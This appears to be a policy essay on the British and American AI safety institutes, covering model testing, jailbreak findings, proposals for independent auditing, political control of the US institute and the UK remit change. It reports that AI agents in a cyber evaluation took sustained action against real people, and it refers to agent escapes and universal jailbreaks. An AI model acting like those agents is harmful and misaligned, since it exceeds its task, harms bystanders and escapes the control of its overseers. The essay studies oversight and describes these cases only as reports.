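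Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break are still a real obstacle for a novice, and testing probably helped to strengthen them. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and led to fixes. Adam Beaumont was UK AISI's director and was listing its achievements, but the Trends Report also partly attributes the improvement to faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. It also credits companies' own training and monitoring, so UK AISI can claim only part of the credit. This is still the best evidence that testing makes models safer, even though testing cannot show that they are safe.

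Finding a dangerous ability in a closed model may give defenders only about half a year to prepare before it appears in open-weight models, whose safeguards users can strip cheaply. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

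Testing itself has also become dangerous. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. Staff had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work. But testers still face a trade-off, because sealing off a test to make it safer also makes it less realistic, and so its results are harder to rely on.

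### Proposals for better evidence

By autumn 2026, doubts about testing were common in Washington too. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing systems and of how the United States governs new risks.

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US institute and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, thinks that testing happens too late. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) compares it to checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when testers can no longer learn which step went wrong. The Hugging Face hack supports this argument. Taylor regrets that the US institute never had the money or access to put its own testers inside AI companies, and wants Congress to pay for this now.

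Taylor also wants the US institute to publish a set of standard tests alongside the government's classified ones. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy a system unless the seller showed which tests it had passed, by what method and with how much uncertainty. One objection is that publishing a test helps people cheat. Taylor replies that people trust the algorithms protecting government secrets because those algorithms are public.

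The comparison with encryption is only partly right, because a good encryption method stays secure after everyone has read it, while a test question becomes much less useful once a model has trained on the answer. The US institute could get most of the benefit of openness by publishing its methods and results while keeping some questions secret. It could also use new problems whose answers a computer can check, as mathematicians now do with AI-written proofs, but few questions about bioweapons or manipulation have such answers.

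The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, is more concerned with who does the testing. Its paper *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to developers, so that companies could no longer choose lenient ones. The group overstates the problem in saying that safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or their chosen vendors, because government institutes test models too. And since the scheme is optional, the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

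Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and cannot take money from the developers. But they depend on the Defense Department, so they would be better able to catch technical mistakes than to resist political pressure.

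None of these proposals settles what the tests should be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, notes that experts have not agreed on how to evaluate even cyber, chemical and biological abilities, let alone loss of control. The framework would leave the US institute to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would test. Britain is not much further along. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) still invited developers to help work out good practice that might one day become formal standards. Until those standards exist, an accredited auditor could confirm that a company had run its tests honestly, but not that passing them was strong evidence of safety.

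## Is the institute independent, and has the turn to security narrowed its work?

The American government has restricted what its institute can publish and brought its officials closer to the White House. There is much weaker evidence that AI companies have captured either the British or the American institute, and most of it shows that companies had opportunities to influence the institutes, not that they changed any findings. The turn from "safety" to "security" removed bias from UK AISI's stated remit, but it probably changed the institute's testing less than critics feared, because UK AISI had concentrated on weapons, hacking and autonomous AI from early on.

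### How companies could capture an institute

Regulatory capture happens when a public body starts to serve the industry it should be scrutinising. This can happen without bribery, because officials who need a company's cooperation may stop asking it awkward questions.

Araujo and colleagues worry that closeness to companies could weaken oversight, especially where that oversight rests on voluntary commitments that came from the companies. They also worry that voluntary cooperation could make governments less keen to regulate. In support, they cite a magazine article that made this prediction in November 2023, the month Britain and the United States announced their institutes, before either institute had a record.

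The evidence on dependence is now mixed. UK AISI's Trends Report did not name the companies whose safeguards it had broken, but the institute does find faults. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US institute. If dependence has softened UK AISI's work, it is more likely to have affected its public statements than its testing, but this is a guess.

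Staff also move between institutes and companies. Paul Christiano led model alignment at OpenAI before he became head of safety at the US institute, and Jake Taylor helped set up that institute and went on to run an AI company. UK AISI's specialists could earn more in the private sector, and anyone who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. None of this shows that anyone has been lenient with a former or future employer. In the clearest case where a company connection mattered, it counted against the person who had it. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over the US institute, and Transformer reports that hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason.

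Confidentiality is harder to judge because institutes have to protect the trade secrets they see, and outsiders cannot tell what else a company has asked an institute to keep quiet. In May 2026, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. The removal is direct evidence of growing secrecy, but it does not show that the agreements contain anything improper.

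British ministers have mostly given reasons other than voluntary testing for not regulating AI, and two of them have made their case without relying on UK AISI. In 2025, Feryal Clark pointed to existing regulators. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already forbids training a frontier model there. A lawyer told Breese that the copyright claim overstated English law.

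The case for concern about industry capture is stronger in the United States. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will check that they comply. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. If companies could write their own standards, they would have little need to capture the institute.

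Araujo and colleagues propose that institutes be transparent and that they stick to technical work while other agencies regulate. They acknowledge a drawback to separating the two roles, since an agency with both technical expertise and regulatory power might write better rules. Transparency is the better remedy because it would let outsiders test for capture. If an institute published its agreements, the dates on which it got each model and the changes developers requested to its reports, researchers could check whether generous companies got gentler treatment.

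### Political control of the American institute

In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the US institute to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while officials carried out that month's executive order. The instruction came amid fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The institute could still test models and share its results within government. A White House spokeswoman said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

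Security is a good reason to withhold findings that would help an attacker, but not to stop the reports altogether. An institute can publish a model's score and withhold the method, as UK AISI does.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the institute publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepted that the National Security Agency should have a role in testing, but argued that published research helps American developers and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked why the institute no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's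 own AI Action Plan, the institute was supposed to study both.

The halt was not total, however. Khanna also cites a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which appeared on NIST's website in July. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. So officials were apparently deciding case by case what the public could see, and they released a critical report on a foreign competitor. That is consistent with a concern for national security, but also with a wish to protect American companies from embarrassment.

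The institute also had little influence over the summer's biggest decision. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw it, and Chris Fall, the institute's head, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists susceptibility to outside interests among the reasons to distrust the administration's oversight of AI. On these accounts, companies can influence American policy by appealing to officials above the institute.

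Fall left in July after three months. Khanna's letter says in one place that he resigned and in another that he was ousted. NIST's director has also run the institute since then.

In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier. A White House official explained the move by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

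An Associated Press investigation followed in November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said institute officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would politicise safety decisions, or that someone would alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, but said it had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned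 a report on risks.

The administration's argument for coordination has some merit. In June, decision-makers seemed to be ignoring the institute's test results, and testers who report to them are more likely to be heard. But the White House could get that benefit from a formal arrangement with a written record. Under an informal one, nobody can later establish who saw a finding or asked for a change. The Associated Press did not report that anyone had altered a finding, but with the reports halted, outsiders could not tell if someone had. The government has also kept its testing framework secret.

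The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the institute's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, making it harder to abolish. But the act might not have helped Burns or kept the institute publishing its reports. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would deal more directly with what happened in 2026.

UK AISI is close to its government too. Jade Leung has a second job as the prime minister's adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. These links are a source of influence, as Transformer says, but a prime minister's adviser may also hesitate to embarrass the prime minister. Yet UK AISI kept publishing through 2026, and in August it disclosed that its own test agents had acted against real people, which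 an institute under tight political control would probably have concealed.

### What the new names changed

The UK institute's stated remit has changed. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, from November 2023, the UK government promised work on "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025, it announced that the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and the team's first subjects would include AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

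Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said much the same in Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. Their account roughly fits the institute's early evaluations but not its remit, which had explicitly included bias.

Kyle defended the narrower focus by arguing that security matters most and that others were dealing with the rest. In a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), he listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and argued that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He said his department handled bias elsewhere, and Parallel Parliament (2025) records that he gave the Fairness Innovation Challenge as an example. A small institute does need to choose its priorities.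 But the government abolished Kyle's department in July 2026, so his assurance now depends on how committed whoever inherited the work on bias is to continuing it.

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope. He warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed and said it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for them. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, interpreted a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses of AI, which carry their own dangers.

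UK AISI's later publications suggest that it still works on the more speculative side of safety, even though "Security" has replaced "Safety" in its name. The Trends Report and the institute's December 2026 work on oversight both deal with loss of control. Bias, however, is no longer in the remit, so the institute has no obligation to spend money or staff time on it.

The disclaimer about freedom of speech is odd, because the 2023 announcement gave the institute no role in policing speech. It makes more sense as an answer to people who regard tests for bias and misinformation as censorship. Lutnick made that complaint openly when he renamed the American institute four months later, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". It would be speculation to say that British ministers had Washington in mind.

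Lutnick wanted the American institute to study "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", along with foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States signed in 2023, also named disinformation and problems controlling AI. The word "demonstrable" seemed to exclude loss of control, which many people then considered hypothetical. It would be hard to exclude loss of control on those grounds after the agent escapes of 2026.

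Observers disagreed about how much the American change mattered. FedScoop found the institute's main role "more or less the same". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from managing long-term risk towards speed and global competition. Both are right, because the testing continued but the institute also acquired the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That job gives it an official duty to take its industry's side in some disputes, which threatens its independence more directly than staff moving to and from OpenAI.

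The American government still cared about the content of models' output. It wanted the institute to check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, which is in effect a test for political bias.

### Too narrow, too broad or unnecessary

The Joint Committee on Human Rights credits the British government with reducing some AI risks, "especially around national security", but finds that people are poorly protected from many others. It heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and scan faces in public without consent. It also objects that developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even when those organisations are less able to prevent harm.

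Restoring bias to UK AISI's remit would help only a little with these cases. Many involve specialised systems and decisions by a prison, an employer or a police force, and testing a frontier model would not reveal bias in those. The committee's remedy, an AI Bill and a new regulator, suits them better. There is still an argument for the institute to do some bias testing, because thousands of products may inherit a fault from one widely used model, and UK AISI sees that model before anyone else in government. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes publish their priorities in order, with reasons. This would at least show whether the institute planned to return to bias later or had dropped it permanently.

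Critics on the other side, especially American interest groups, say that a focus on safety harms innovation and helps China. This is a better argument against strict regulation than against an institute that cannot delay a release. Companies spend some staff time on its tests, but they also get free expert help in finding faults. In June 2026, OpenAI called for the US institute to be strengthened. This suggests that OpenAI did not see the testing as much of a burden, but it is little evidence of the institute's independence, because companies might well prefer a weak overseer to a strong one. The most disruptive American intervention of the year, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, came from politicians who had largely bypassed the institute.

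Critics say the institutes duplicate the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, which already write technical standards and have established procedures and wider membership. New institutes could blur responsibility and add bureaucracy. The institutes also came from rich countries, while China has pushed for international cooperation to run mainly through the United Nations, where developing countries have more of a say. Araujo and colleagues reply that the older organisations are often too slow for AI and that institutes can supply them with technical work. This division of labour is sensible as long as the institutes hand the work over instead of competing to set the final standard.

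Duplication inside governments may be the bigger waste. The June 2026 executive order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Some American officials complained that this gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

### Should UK AISI help build a testing industry?

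Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want UK AISI to do more than test models before release. They think the interruption to its access that autumn showed how fragile this testing is. Among other things, they propose that the institute support the British market for AI assurance, meaning companies that test AI systems and check claims about them. UK AISI would develop Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard. It would also help set requirements for companies that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify those that met them.

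They acknowledge that this goes beyond the institute's current remit and would need a political decision, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. UK AISI would still have useful work to do if every frontier developer stopped cooperating, so the companies would have less leverage over it. More private testers would also help with the everyday harms that the institute now leaves to others, because they could examine a finished product in the hospital or office that uses it.

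But the proposal would create a set of companies with an interest in UK AISI's decisions. Testing firms would want requirements they could meet cheaply but foreign competitors could not. UK AISI staff could leave to join them, and firms trained on Inspect would lobby to keep it as the standard. AI developers would also pay many of the firms that test them, so they could gain influence indirectly by choosing lenient testers.

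The government's hopes for growth would add to the pressure. It calculates that the British assurance industry, which now adds a little over £1 billion a year to the economy, could add nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. An institute that had to help meet such a target would find it awkward to announce that the industry's tests were unreliable, and they may well be unreliable for some years.

Leaving certification to the accreditation service is a useful safeguard, because the institute would not be judging individual firms. But it is not enough if the same officials both promote the industry and write its requirements. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. UK AISI could provide the software and scientific advice while the business department took charge of growing the market. The institute should also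 be free to publish evidence that a certified test doesn't work.
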